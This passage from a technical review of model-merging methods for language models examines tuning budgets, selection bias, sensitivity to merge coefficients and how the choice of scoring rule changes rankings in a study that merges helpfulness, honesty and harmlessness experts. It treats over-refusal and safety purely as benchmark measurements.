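Methods with more tuning tries did not always rank higher. DARE had 30 tries and finished near the bottom, while Localize-and-Stitch had none and finished first. But the zero understates how much Localize-and-Stitch was tuned, because the method trains on examples from each task, which tunes it more thoroughly than trying ten values of λ.

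Comparing weight averaging with Task Arithmetic shows the effect of tuning more clearly. Averaging the weights of five experts is the same as Task Arithmetic with λ = 0.2, one of the ten values in the search, so the two methods differ only in whether λ was tuned. Tuning raised average normalised performance by 4.1 points, more than most of the gaps between neighbouring methods in that study. The gain was 15.9 points on Llama-3.2-3B but less than 2 points on four of the other base models, two of which gained nothing.

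### Selection bias

Tuning can improve a merge, but it can also make one look better than it is. Suppose that all settings are equally good and that each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. This is roughly the standard error on IFEval at a score of 50%. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one score is less than x standard deviations above the true value. The best of k scores stays below that level only if all k do, which has probability

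Φ(x)ᵏ

Setting this to one half gives the typical error of the best score. For ten settings, Φ(x) must be 0.933, so x is 1.5 and the best score is typically 3 points too high. For thirty, Φ(x) must be 0.977, so x is 2 and the best score is typically 4 points too high.

Real settings produce less bias because their errors are correlated. Merges at λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.4 will usually get the same questions right, and an error that they share raises or lowers both scores without affecting which one is higher. If r is the correlation between the errors, only the unshared part counts, and its standard deviation is

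2√(1 − r)

When two models score about 50% and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions, r is 0.8. The bias is then less than half as large:

| Settings tried | Bias in points, independent errors | Bias in points, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 2.9 |

Real settings also differ in quality. If only four of thirty come close to the best, the other 26 rarely score highest by chance, so the bias is closer to that of a search over four settings.

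A bias of one or two points from choosing a setting on the test questions is as large as many published differences between methods. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. A method that searches more settings may still score higher on the second set, but this would reflect a better setting rather than bias.

### Tuning on substitute tasks

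Most of the tests that He and colleagues used have no separate questions for tuning, so they tuned on substitutes: a collection resembling IFEval for instruction following, science questions from MMLU for mathematics, CoNaLa for coding, LAMBADA for multilingual skill and WildJailbreak for safety. They did not use the final test questions for tuning, so selection bias on the substitutes did not carry over to the reported scores.

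The best setting for the substitute may not be the best for the target, a problem that affects only the methods that need tuning. LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage and was originally in English, so it may not detect damage to other languages. CoNaLa pairs short code snippets with descriptions, while the final coding tests require complete functions. MMLU's science questions are multiple-choice, so a coefficient that does well on them might not preserve the ability to write out a long calculation.

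On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, tuned Task Arithmetic scored half a point below weight averaging. The options included λ = 0.2, which is equivalent to weight averaging here, so tuning on the substitute tasks must have selected a value that did slightly worse on the real tests. The gap is well within the noise, and tuning helped on six of the eight base models, so the substitute tasks were useful on the whole.

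Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, found some support for tuning on related tasks. They varied each method's settings and measured performance on the experts' own tasks and on new combinations of skills. Settings that did well on one generally did well on the other. In their language experiment, however, methods that did better on the experts' own tasks tended to do worse on new combinations. Related tasks may therefore be adequate for choosing λ within a method but misleading for choosing between methods.

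Two of the substitutes overlap with other parts of the study. WildJailbreak also supplied training data for the safety experts, so tuning may have favored merges that retained examples from that training. MMLU is also one of the six retention tests, so the tuned methods may have an advantage over weight averaging on that test.

### How sensitive the methods are to λ and sparsity

Hitit and colleagues chose their settings by merging all twelve experts and measuring average accuracy on the same tests they used for the final comparison. For Task Arithmetic, they chose λ = 1. Accuracy barely changed between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.9 and dropped only at λ = 10.

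That value is smaller than it looks, because the paper's version of Task Arithmetic averages the task vectors. For twelve experts, it corresponds to a λ of about 0.08 in the usual formula. The formula in the main text shows a plain sum, and only the appendix explains that a normalisation setting in MergeKit divides this sum by the experts' total weight. Defaults vary between tools, and the documentation for PaddlePaddle's merging tools lists normalisation as off. Anyone who copies a value of λ without checking this setting could move the model twelve times as far as intended.

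A curve that looks flat can also hide differences that matter in this study. At λ = 0 the merged model is the base model, so accuracy must rise by about one point somewhere between λ = 0 and λ = 1. This gain is the whole advantage of Task Arithmetic, and it is hard to see on a plot that includes the collapse at λ = 10.

TIES was much more sensitive to λ. Its accuracy fell steadily as λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9, whatever share of the values Hitit and colleagues kept. They chose a λ of 0.1, the lowest they tried, so the best λ may be lower.

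How close TIES stayed to the base model at λ = 0.1 depends on how the software averages the experts' weight changes. Suppose that the twelve experts' changes are independent and follow the same normal distribution, and that TIES keeps the largest 10% of each expert's values. If the software then divides by all twelve experts, as the printed formula does, the merge moves about 8% as far from the base as Task Arithmetic does at λ = 1. If it divides by the number of experts that agree at each position, as Yadav and colleagues do, the merge moves about 60% as far.

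The sweep fits the second possibility better. Under the first, TIES at λ = 1.9 would move only about one and a half times as far as Task Arithmetic at λ = 1, and Task Arithmetic lost little accuracy when it moved that far. Hitit and colleagues attribute TIES's sensitivity to trimming and sign election, which stop the experts' changes from cancelling out. Dividing by a smaller number would also contribute, and their experiments do not separate the two effects.

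TIES scored lower at every higher coefficient tested, so the low coefficient did not put it at a disadvantage. But such a small coefficient limits what the comparison can show about sign election, because a merge that barely changes the base model will score about the same as the base model. Comparing TIES and Task Arithmetic at the same distance from the base model would be more informative.

Sparsity had a less regular effect. TIES scored best when it kept either very few values or nearly all of them. Hitit and colleagues kept 10%, because TIES becomes almost the same as Task Arithmetic when it keeps nearly all values. They therefore did not choose the setting by score alone. They used λ = 1 for TSV-Merge and Iso-C, and their appendix reports no sweep of λ for either. These two methods moved the weights furthest, so they could have benefited most from a smaller λ.

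Tam and colleagues also found that Task Arithmetic and TIES were sensitive to λ, whereas DARE worked with different drop rates as long as λ was well chosen. They note that most papers report only the best setting, which hides this sensitivity. Weight averaging and Fisher Merging performed reasonably without tuning.

Even a carefully tuned λ may be a poor compromise if the experts need different coefficients. *Sens-Merging* (2025) calculates one for each expert from how strongly its parameters affect different tasks. Across three base models, the coefficients were 0.51 to 0.64 for mathematics experts, 0.25 to 0.31 for chat experts and 0.12 to 0.18 for coding experts. These values come from a formula, so they may not be the best. But searching for separate coefficients soon takes a lot of compute, because trying ten values for each of five experts means testing 100,000 combinations.

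Some methods aim to make tuning unnecessary. *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports good results for its own method with the same setting, 0.7, on models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the same experiments, Sens-Merging needed scaling coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8 and temperatures from 1 to 6, and TIES also needed adjustment. The most stable method was the paper's own, so an independent test would be useful.

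Searches over λ with the same number of steps may not be equally fine for every merging method. *CABS* (2025) points out that DARE scales up the values it keeps, so each step in λ changes them more, ten times as much when DARE drops 90% of the values. The paper therefore gives DARE a finer search. This matters when comparing DARE with methods that drop values without rescaling the rest. For comparing DARE with Task Arithmetic, the ordinary grid is already fair on average, because DARE's rescaling preserves the expected weights.

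### Merges found by search

A search can try far more settings than a person would. Akiba and colleagues used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws a group of candidate settings, scores them and draws the next group near the best ones. Each candidate had six numbers, a weight and a density for each of the three models. The algorithm tried 1,000 candidates and kept the one whose merged model solved the most of 1,069 school word problems in Japanese.

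These problems were translated from the GSM8K test set and did not include any of the 250 final test problems. Akiba and colleagues first considered the GSM8K training set, but the mathematics models had already trained on it, so their scores on it were unreliable. The table gives results on the 250 test problems and on a set of nine Japanese language tests.

| Model | Japanese mathematics | Japanese language tests |
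|---|---|---|
| Japanese model | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, tutorial settings | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE with TIES, tutorial settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best model after further fine-tuning | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| DARE with TIES, searched settings | 52.0 | 70.5 |

The searched merge kept its large lead on new problems, so selection bias on the 1,069 search problems cannot explain that lead. It also beat a model fine-tuned on the same problems by 8.8 points, slightly more than the half-width of the confidence interval for an unpaired difference.

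Part of the searched merge's gain on the nine language tests comes from one test made up of Japanese mathematics problems. On the other eight, the merge averages 73.1 and the original Japanese model 70.6, which reduces the lead from 4.4 points to 2.5.

Akiba and colleagues also searched over paths through the layers of two models, which produces a larger model. Applying this method to the merge they had found by search raised its mathematics score from 52.0 to 55.2. But they tried the possible pairings and orders of models and reported the best scores in their results table. If they chose the best combination by its score on the 250 test problems, selection bias could explain the 3.2-point gain, even though the search never used those problems.

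A larger pool of models does not necessarily help. In another experiment, adding up to four irrelevant models left the mathematics score between 46.8 and 50.0, and adding eight lowered it to 40.8. Giving different groups of layers their own settings also brought no notable improvement, which Akiba and colleagues attribute to the limited amount of data for the search.

Testing the candidates takes most of the computation in such a search. *MERGE³* (2025) tests them on a small set of questions and estimates the full score with item response theory, a statistical method for exams that models the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question. It assumes that the merged model's ability is a weighted sum of its ingredients' abilities. The paper acknowledges that interference can break this assumption, but argues that it holds for merges that improve on their ingredients. However,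 a search also has to reject merges that don't improve on their ingredients, and the estimate may be too high for those.

Song and Zheng describe a simpler precaution, searching on small subsets and then checking the best candidates on full benchmarks. *Mergenetic* (2025), a software library for evolutionary merging, includes a final test on unseen questions. *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization* (2025) predicts each merge's score instead of measuring it, so that researchers can compare search algorithms with less computation. Any flaw in the predictions would affect all the algorithms, and an algorithm might rank first by exploiting it.

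### Prompts, answer extraction and length

Test procedures can also change which model scores highest. Akiba and colleagues report scores on the Japanese mathematics problems under two procedures. The first gives no examples in the prompt, takes the last number in the response as the answer and requires the reasoning to be in Japanese. The second, which is part of the set of nine language tests, differs in its prompts and number of examples, among other things.

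| Model | First procedure | Second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model | 9.6 | 29.6 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 38.8 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| Searched merge of weights | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Searched merge with added layers | 55.2 | 40.0 |

Abel beats WizardMath by 11.6 points under the first procedure and loses by 10.8 under the second. Both gaps are larger than the half-width for an unpaired difference. The two merges also swap ranks, though their 3.2-point gap under the first procedure could be chance. Several conditions changed at once, so the table does not show which caused the reversals. The language requirement may be important, because the first procedure gives no credit to a mathematics model that reasons correctly in English.

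Answer extraction is a particular problem for merged models because the models they combine may have learned different answer formats. For this reason, Akiba and colleagues took the last number in the output as the answer, and found that this worked in almost all cases. A stricter rule could penalise a merge for mixing two formats, much as the tool-use test of Cai and colleagues gave no credit for a correct function call in the wrong form. However, under the last-number rule, a correct answer is marked wrong if the model follows it with a remark containing another number.

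Examples in the prompt show a model what form the answer should take, which might help a merged model that no longer answers in the expected format. He et al. gave eight worked examples for GSM8K and none for MATH. Hitit et al. gave none on fourteen of their sixteen tests, three on one test and five on another. Neither study varied the number of examples while keeping the merged models fixed, so the effect of that number alone on the ranking of methods is unknown.

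The same is true of the **chat template**, the markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Hitit and colleagues used no template, although their Llama experts come from instruction-tuned models that normally receive one. A template could favour merges that preserve the conversational training, but they did not compare results with and without one.

The evidence on **decoding**, the way a model chooses each word, concerns language models in general, as in Miller's analysis of temperature. Akiba and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable word. This makes a test repeatable but does not show whether another merge would score highest under random sampling.

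**Response length** also differs between merged models. *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models* plots accuracy against length and reports that its merging method produced shorter responses with higher accuracy. If a test limits response length, a merged model that produces long solutions may be cut off before it reaches an answer. Changing the limit could therefore change which of two merging methods scores higher.

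### Equal tuning budgets or default settings

The argument for equal tuning budgets is that trying more settings helps any method. If TIES is tuned over thirty settings and Task Arithmetic over ten, part of the difference in their scores may come from the search. Researchers could use twenty more tries with Task Arithmetic to test separate coefficients for the experts that matter most.

Giving each method the same number of tries is still only roughly fair, because thirty values of a single λ may produce very similar merges, while thirty combinations of λ and sparsity cover a wider range. Methods also differ in the time and memory they need. He et al. found that TIES and DARE took the longest in total because of their tuning. Localize-and-Stitch was quick but needed about as much memory as full fine-tuning.

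Comparing methods at their default settings is relevant to people who have no data for tuning, and it also tests each method's recommended settings. Tam and colleagues argue that sensitivity to settings should count as a limitation. On this view, it is unfair to compare a method that works on the first attempt with one that needs thirty, unless the result accounts for those attempts.

A default chosen for one kind of model may not work for another. He and colleagues often got poor results from RegMean's recommended value of 0.9. They also had to let the dataless version of Localize-and-Stitch keep more than the recommended 5–10% of values on larger models. Yadav and colleagues recommend λ = 1 for TIES, but Hitit and colleagues found that it scored lower than λ = 0.1 did with their expert models. MergeKit had no defaults, so Akiba and colleagues used settings from a tutorial, and TIES then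 solved fewer mathematics problems than any of the models that were merged. That result is poor evidence against TIES, because better settings helped the combination of DARE and TIES so much.

The appropriate comparison depends on how much tuning the user can do. Someone without validation data needs results at default settings, while someone who can run thirty evaluations needs results after tuning over thirty settings. Researchers can provide both by publishing the validation and test scores of every setting they tried. Readers could then draw ten of the thirty TIES settings at random, pick the one with the best validation score, and compare its test score with that of Task Arithmetic, also tuned over ten settings.

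## Experiments on merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Developers usually train chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims can conflict. A model that refuses more requests gives less help to dangerous users, but also to everyone else. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen merging methods on all three aims and combined eleven tests into one final score. The paper's own method, RESM, came first on both base models. The ranking of the other methods depends heavily on how the final score combines the tests. On Llama, a single test of over-refusal largely determines that ranking.

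### Five experts and thirteen merging methods

The base models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Yang and colleagues trained the experts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same question to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The pairs came from ten datasets with labels for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. They trained one expert for each of these five labels.

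The paper's tables list RESM and twelve existing merging methods. Nine of the twelve are weight averaging, Rewarded Soup, Model Stock, Task Arithmetic, TIES, DARE, DELLA, Breadcrumbs and TSV-Merge, and the other three each combine TIES with one of DARE, DELLA and Breadcrumbs. Rewarded Soup is a weighted average of models trained for different aims. Breadcrumbs drops both the smallest and the largest values of each task vector. "DELLA" here means only the random dropping, and DELLA-TIES adds sign election.

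| Aim | Tests |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | MATH, GSM8K, ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, MMLU, MBPP+, HumanEval+, MT-Bench |
| Honesty | HaluEval-Wild (500 queries) |
| Harmlessness | Salad-Bench (1,817 harmful requests), OR-Bench (1,319 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) |

MT-Bench has 80 questions, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10. On Salad-Bench, a judging model counts safe replies. OR-Bench measures over-refusal. The paper reports the share of harmless requests that a model answers, so a higher score is better on every test.

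Yang and colleagues average the test scores for each aim and calculate the relative gain over the base model. The final score is the average of the three gains. On Llama, RESM gained 1.4% in helpfulness, 8.8% in honesty and 34.7% in harmlessness, for a final score of 15.0%. TSV-Merge was second with 13.0%. On Mistral, the same two methods led with 3.4% and 2.4%.

### The case for RESM

RESM changes TSV-Merge in two ways. The first responds to what Yang and colleagues call preference noise, meaning stray weight changes that preference training leaves in each expert. They merged 3, 6, 9 and 12 experts and found that removing outlying values improved the merge, and that the benefit grew with the number of experts. RESM therefore adjusts the strength of each expert's patterns in each layer. With Oᵢ for the total size of expert i's changes that lie more than three standard deviations above the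 mean for their row, the expert's weight is

αᵢ = Oᵢ / (O₁ + … + Oₙ)

The second change concerns how many patterns to keep. TSV-Merge keeps the same share in every layer, but Yang and colleagues found that some layers need many more patterns than others to retain 95% of the strength of a weight change. In a layer of width d, RESM keeps

k = d(0.2 + 0.6Ω)

patterns per expert, where Ω is the share of weight changes smaller than 0.1.

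On Llama, the pattern-count rule alone raised the final score from 13.0% to 13.6%, the outlier weights alone raised it to 13.7%, and the two together raised it to 15.0%. RESM also beat two versions of TSV-Merge that used existing techniques for handling outliers, which reached 13.2% and 13.5%. On Mistral, its scores varied less between random seeds than those of DARE-TIES. These results are reasonable evidence that RESM improves on TSV-Merge in this setting.

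It is less certain that RESM improves for the stated reasons. Its formula gives the most weight to the expert with the most outlying changes, but the paper's appendix describes the opposite. The weights also add up to 1, so RESM averages the experts' changes, whereas the printed formula for TSV-Merge adds them in full. Part of the difference between the methods could therefore come from the size of the change, as in the comparison of Task Arithmetic and Iso-C by Hitit and colleagues.

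The rule for k may not adapt at all. The experts' learning rate was at most 0.0000005, and the training algorithm, Adam, moves a weight by roughly that much per step. Moving a weight by 0.1 would take about 200,000 steps, or 26 million pairs of answers at the paper's batch size of 128. Unless the software rescales the changes first, nearly all of them are below 0.1, so RESM keeps 80% of the directions in every layer. Five experts would then need four times as many directions as a layer can fit at right angles. TSV-Merge avoids this crowding by keeping a fifth of the directions from each expert.

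### How much each test counts

The final score gives the tests very different weights. If an aim has m tests and the base model averages B on them, one extra point on one test raises the final score by

100 / (3mB)

percentage points.

| One extra point on | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| any one helpfulness test | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Salad-Bench or OR-Bench | 0.28 | 0.22 |

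A test's influence on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary between merges. On Llama, OR-Bench scores range from 28 to 70, which shifts the final score by about 12 points. MMLU scores vary by about 0.2, which shifts it by less than 0.02. The rank correlation between the final score and OR-Bench alone is about 0.97, so the other ten tests barely affect the order.

The differences on OR-Bench are too large to be explained by sampling error. OR-Bench is about as large as GSM8K, so the 95% margin of error for an unpaired difference is at most 3.8 points. Llama has more room to improve than Mistral because its base model answers only 27% of the harmless requests, compared with 75% for Mistral's.

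Averaging OR-Bench with Salad-Bench also hides a conflict between them. Their rank correlation across the Llama merges is about −0.53, so merges that answer more harmless requests tend to give more unsafe replies to harmful ones. If Salad-Bench is the only measure of harmlessness, DELLA-TIES falls from third place to last, and its final score drops from +11.1% to about −1.3%. Breadcrumbs comes first with about +4.2%, and RESM is fourth with about +3.0%.

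This recalculation tests how sensitive the ranking is, but over-refusal still matters. *OR-Bench* (2024) reports both refusals of harmless requests and acceptance of toxic ones. On Mistral, RESM and TSV-Merge stay first and second with Salad-Bench alone, but DELLA-TIES again drops to last.

### One honesty test and an unscaled rating

Honesty counts for a third of the final score but is measured by only one test. *HaluEval-Wild* (Zhu, Yang and Sun, 2024) contains 500 difficult queries from real conversations with ChatGPT, 100 of each of five types, such as requests for information that the model cannot have and problems that need complex reasoning. It includes only queries that caused Alpaca, an early open chat model, to make something up. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and passes it if the two are consistent or if the tested model admits that it can't help.

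On the 500 honesty queries, RESM scored 58.2% with Llama and TSV-Merge scored 56.2%, a difference of about ten answers. Those ten answers account for 1.2 of the 2.0 points by which RESM leads in the final score. However, the honesty lead could be chance. TSV-Merge's honesty score has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods is ±6.1 points without pairing. With pairing, the interval would still be ±2.8 points if exactly one of the two models passed on only 10% of the queries.

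The same ten answers are why RESM's two components seemed to work better together than apart. The pattern-count rule alone left honesty at 56.2% and the outlier weights alone raised it to 56.8%, so most of the apparent extra benefit from combining them comes from the 1.4-point rise to 58.2% on this test. An earlier version of the paper, which called the method R-TSVM, reported 57.2% for the full method, and the one-point revision adds 0.6 points to the final score.

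MT-Bench, the only test of open-ended conversation among the eight benchmarks, has the opposite problem and barely affects the final score. The helpfulness average combines its rating out of 10 with percentages, so a full point on the rating counts no more than one percentage point on GSM8K. The Llama base model scores 8.25 on MT-Bench. A merge that answered every question as badly as possible would score 1, which would lower its final score by 0.5 points, less than five wrong answers on HaluEval-Wild would.

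### Dividing by the base model's score

Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment with three experts instead of five. They first trained a model in three successive stages, on data for helpfulness with honesty, then helpfulness with harmlessness, then helpfulness alone. For the merges, they trained a separate expert from the base model on each stage's data. On Llama, RESM again came first and TSV-Merge second. The two harmlessness tests conflicted even more clearly than before, with a rank correlation of −0.91.

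TSV-Merge raised the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 27% to 75%. The same change is a 179% relative gain if one counts answers, but a 66% relative reduction if one counts refusals (from 73% to 25%), as *OR-Bench* does.

The order of the calculation also matters. Yang and colleagues average the Salad-Bench and OR-Bench scores, then divide by the base model's average. Calculating the relative gain on each test first, then averaging the gains, would mean dividing the OR-Bench score by 27 instead of by an average of 59. With everything else unchanged, DELLA would then rank first with 33.5%, followed by DARE, DELLA-TIES and Task Arithmetic, and RESM would be fifth with 30.7%. On Mistral, the order makes little difference because the base model scores about the same on both tests.

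### Four ways to rank the same merges

The next table ranks the Llama merges from the second experiment in four ways, using the published score on each test. The first column follows the paper's calculation. The second uses Salad-Bench alone for harmlessness. The third averages all eleven tests equally, with MT-Bench multiplied by ten. The fourth ranks the merges from 1 to 13 on each test, then orders them by average rank, lowest first.

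| Method | Paper's calculation | Salad-Bench alone | Eleven tests equally | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TSV-Merge | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| DELLA-TIES | 3 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| DARE | 4 | 11 | 10 | 12= |
| DELLA | 5 | 13 | 12 | 12= |
| Task Arithmetic | 6 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| TIES | 7 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| DARE-TIES | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Breadcrumbs-TIES | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Breadcrumbs | 10 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
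| Rewarded Soup | 11 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Weight averaging | 12 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Model Stock | 13 | 7 | 13 | 9 |

RESM ranks first under all four calculations, which supports the paper's main claim. Below the top two, a method's rank can drop sharply depending on the calculation. DELLA and DARE have the two highest OR-Bench scores, 87 and 86, and rank fifth and fourth under the paper's calculation. They tie for last by average rank because they do poorly on almost every other benchmark. Weight averaging and Rewarded Soup rise the most when methods are ordered by average rank instead.

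RESM's position in this table may be unreliable. Its published scores match those of Breadcrumbs-TIES to two decimals on seven of the eight helpfulness tests, including GSM8K, HumanEval+ and MT-Bench. Different merges can easily tie on one or two tests, but seven exact matches are more likely a copying error. The table also gives RESM's helpfulness average as 60.05, but its printed helpfulness scores average 59.68. If someone copied the seven scores into the wrong row, RESM's real helpfulness in this experiment is unknown.

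### Averages, ranks and votes

The usual practice is to rank by average score, which treats a point on any test as equally important. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) criticises this for assuming that all the measures are alike. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) adds that an average makes sense only if the size of the difference between scores is meaningful, which isn't true of some measures, such as interpretability ratings. Multiplying MT-Bench scores by ten gives them the same range as a percentage, but it doesn't guarantee that half a point on MT-Bench is as important as five more problems solved out of a hundred.

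Ranks avoid this difficulty because they use only the order. The average rank in the table is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. Each test counts as a voter, and a merge gets one point for every other merge it beats on that test. *MMTEB* (2025), a large benchmark for models that turn text into numerical representations, ranks its entries this way.

The disadvantage is that a tiny lead can count as much as a large one. The best and worst of the thirteen merges receive ranks at or near 1 and 13 both on MMLU, where they differ by 0.31 points (about 44 of 14,042 questions), and on OR-Bench, where they differ by 58 points. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) criticizes the Borda count for this, saying that its equal steps between ranks amplify noise. The paper prefers the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each system a strength and treats every observed ranking as a partly random outcome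 of those strengths. In the paper's tests on language and vision benchmarks, this model generally recovered the true ranking better than the Borda count did.

A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are included in the comparison. In the table, weight averaging has a slightly better average rank than DARE-TIES. Removing TIES, DARE and Model Stock and re-ranking the remaining ten methods puts DARE-TIES ahead, although neither method's scores have changed. Including several variants of one method can therefore change the order of unrelated methods.

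*Encoder vs Decoder* (2024) proposes a compromise that keeps the size of the differences. On each test, the best model gets 1, and every other model gets 1 plus its distance from the best, measured in standard deviations of the models' scores. A model's average over the tests measures how far it typically is from the best one. This puts all tests on one scale, so MT-Bench needs no special treatment.

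For these merges, though, the standard deviation is about 15 points on OR-Bench and only 0.08 on MMLU. After standardising, a lead of 0.08 points on MMLU, about a dozen questions, would count as much as a lead of 15 points on OR-Bench. Standardising works well when tests use different units, but it lets noise affect the result when one test hardly separates the merges. Dividing each gap by its standard error would avoid this, but larger tests would then count for more simply because of their size.

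Other rules compare two merges at a time. A Condorcet winner is a merge that beats each of the others on a majority of the tests on which the two differ, and *Vote'n'Rank* examines when one exists. RESM is the Condorcet winner here, but it beats weight averaging by only 6 tests to 4, and one of those six wins is by 0.01 points on MATH. *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results across the tests. In its experiments, this was more reliable than averaging scores and sometimes changed which systems ranked best.

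The choice of rule matters less when the gaps between models are large. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports an average score and an average rank for each model. EngGPT2 is well ahead of the other Italian models on both measures, with a lead of more than 15 points in average score. The two measures differ more for models that are close together. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is one of four models that average at least 80%, but by rank it belongs to a second group that includes models averaging below 80%.

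Some merges can be compared without deciding how much each benchmark matters. In the second Llama experiment, DELLA beats DARE and Task Arithmetic on both Salad-Bench and OR-Bench, so it is the better choice for anyone who cares about both tests. Six of the thirteen merges score lower on both tests than some other merge. The remaining seven range from Model Stock, with 91% on Salad-Bench and 29% on OR-Bench, to DELLA, with 87% on both. Choosing among them depends on how many unnecessary refusals one would accept to avoid an unsafe reply.

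Song and Zheng describe how to produce such a range deliberately. With θ_helpful and θ_harmless for two experts, one merges them as

θₘ = (1 − λ)θ_helpful + λθ_harmless

and varies λ to move from one to the other. Applied to a comparison of methods, this suggests testing each method at several coefficients and comparing the resulting curves. A comparison at one setting per method can't distinguish a method that improves the trade-off from one that merely stops at a different point along it. The seven undominated Llama merges may differ mainly in the second way.

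### Llama and Mistral compared

The merging methods' final scores on Llama and Mistral have a rank correlation of about 0.31, close to the average of 0.3 between the base models tested by He and colleagues. Without RESM and TSV-Merge, which lead on both base models, the correlation falls to about −0.14. Removing the two leaders is bound to lower it, but the order of the other eleven methods on one model is a poor guide to their order on the other.

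Neither figure is precise. Two unrelated rankings of thirteen methods would typically have a correlation about 0.29 above or below zero. In the second experiment, the correlation between the Llama and Mistral rankings is 0.39. On Mistral alone, the correlation between the first and second experiments is only 0.15, so changing the experts can reorder the methods even when the base model and the tests stay the same. The highest correlation, 0.68, is between the Llama ranking in the second experiment and the Mistral ranking in the first, which differ in both base model and experts.

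The score's uneven weights explain part of the disagreement in the first experiment. On Llama, OR-Bench dominates the final score. On Mistral, OR-Bench varies only from 71 to 84, which changes the final score by 2.9 points, while HaluEval-Wild varies from 56 to 62, which changes it by 3.1. Models that score higher on one of these tests tend to score lower on the other, with a rank correlation of about −0.46.

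This conflict comes from the experts. The Mistral expert for helpfulness and harmlessness answers 86% of the OR-Bench requests but scores only 51% in honesty, while the honesty expert answers 61% and scores 65% in honesty. DELLA-TIES has the highest OR-Bench score of the Mistral merges and the lowest honesty score, which suggests that it keeps more of the helpfulness and harmlessness expert's behaviour than the other merges do. None of the thirteen merges matches the Mistral base model's honesty score of 62.2%, although most fall short by less than the standard error.

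Sign election also affects the two base models differently. Song and Zheng consider TIES particularly useful for merging models with conflicting values because it keeps the dominant change at each position. The table shows how many points the OR-Bench score changes when a method includes TIES's sign election. The first row compares TIES with Task Arithmetic.

| Method without sign election | Mistral, five experts | Mistral, three experts | Llama, three experts |
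|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | +10.1 | +3.1 | −6.4 |
| DARE | +10.9 | +1.3 | −14.4 |
| DELLA | +13.1 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| Breadcrumbs | +9.6 | +0.2 | −5.1 |

Sign election always reduces over-refusal on Mistral and always increases it on Llama. The four rows are not independent, because they use the same experts and questions, but twelve results show the same pattern. The dominant weight changes in the Mistral experts therefore probably reduce refusals, while those in the Llama experts are probably less consistent in their effect on refusals. Researchers could check this by comparing the experts' task vectors. A general claim that TIES improves or harms alignment would be wrong for one of these base models.

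### A misprint worth six places

The +13.1 for DELLA depends on correcting its OR-Bench score in the Mistral results from 77.20, which is almost certainly a misprint, to 71.20. The printed score and DELLA's 84.36 on Salad-Bench average 80.78, but the printed harmlessness average is 77.78. An OR-Bench score of 71.20 would give exactly 77.78 and would be close to the 71.04 of DARE and Task Arithmetic. The overall average in DELLA's row is also consistent with 77.78.

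With a test score of 71.20, DELLA has a final score of +0.5% and ranks ninth of thirteen. If the test score were 77.20, its final score would be +1.8% and it would rank third. One wrong digit moves the method six places because eleven of the thirteen final scores on Mistral lie within two points. Readers can detect the error only because Yang and colleagues published every test score, whereas many papers report a single alignment score without them.

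The Mistral table in the earlier version has two more errors of this kind. It lists overall averages of 60.50 for weight averaging and 61.49 for DARE-TIES, which should be 60.05 and 61.29. Neither error affects the rankings recalculated here, because they are based on the individual test scores or the averages for each aim.

### Merging compared with mixing the training data

Yang and colleagues' NeurIPS study also compared merging with training one model on a mixture of all the preference data. The best mixture used Hummer, which filters out data that push a model in conflicting directions. On Llama, its final score was 10.2%, compared with 13.0% for TSV-Merge, and on Mistral it was 1.5%, compared with 2.4%.

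On Llama, the mixture scored higher than TSV-Merge on helpfulness, 60.4 against 59.3, and the two were within a point on honesty. TSV-Merge came out ahead because of harmlessness, where it scored 78.6 and the mixture 73.2. The advantage of merging on Llama therefore depends on the average of Salad-Bench and OR-Bench, as does the ranking of the merging methods. Some existing merges did worse than the mixture, and on Mistral, Rewarded Soup and Breadcrumbs scored slightly below even the base model, so the result favours only some merging methods over mixing.

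An earlier paper with the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), made a similar comparison for safety in six languages. Merging improved safety by up to 10% and general performance by up to 8%. These are the largest gains found, so they are subject to selection bias and are a poor guide to the gain in a typical language. The study still gives some reason to think that the advantage of merging isn't limited to English or to the eleven tests used by Yang and colleagues.

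### Merging with a limit on lost alignment

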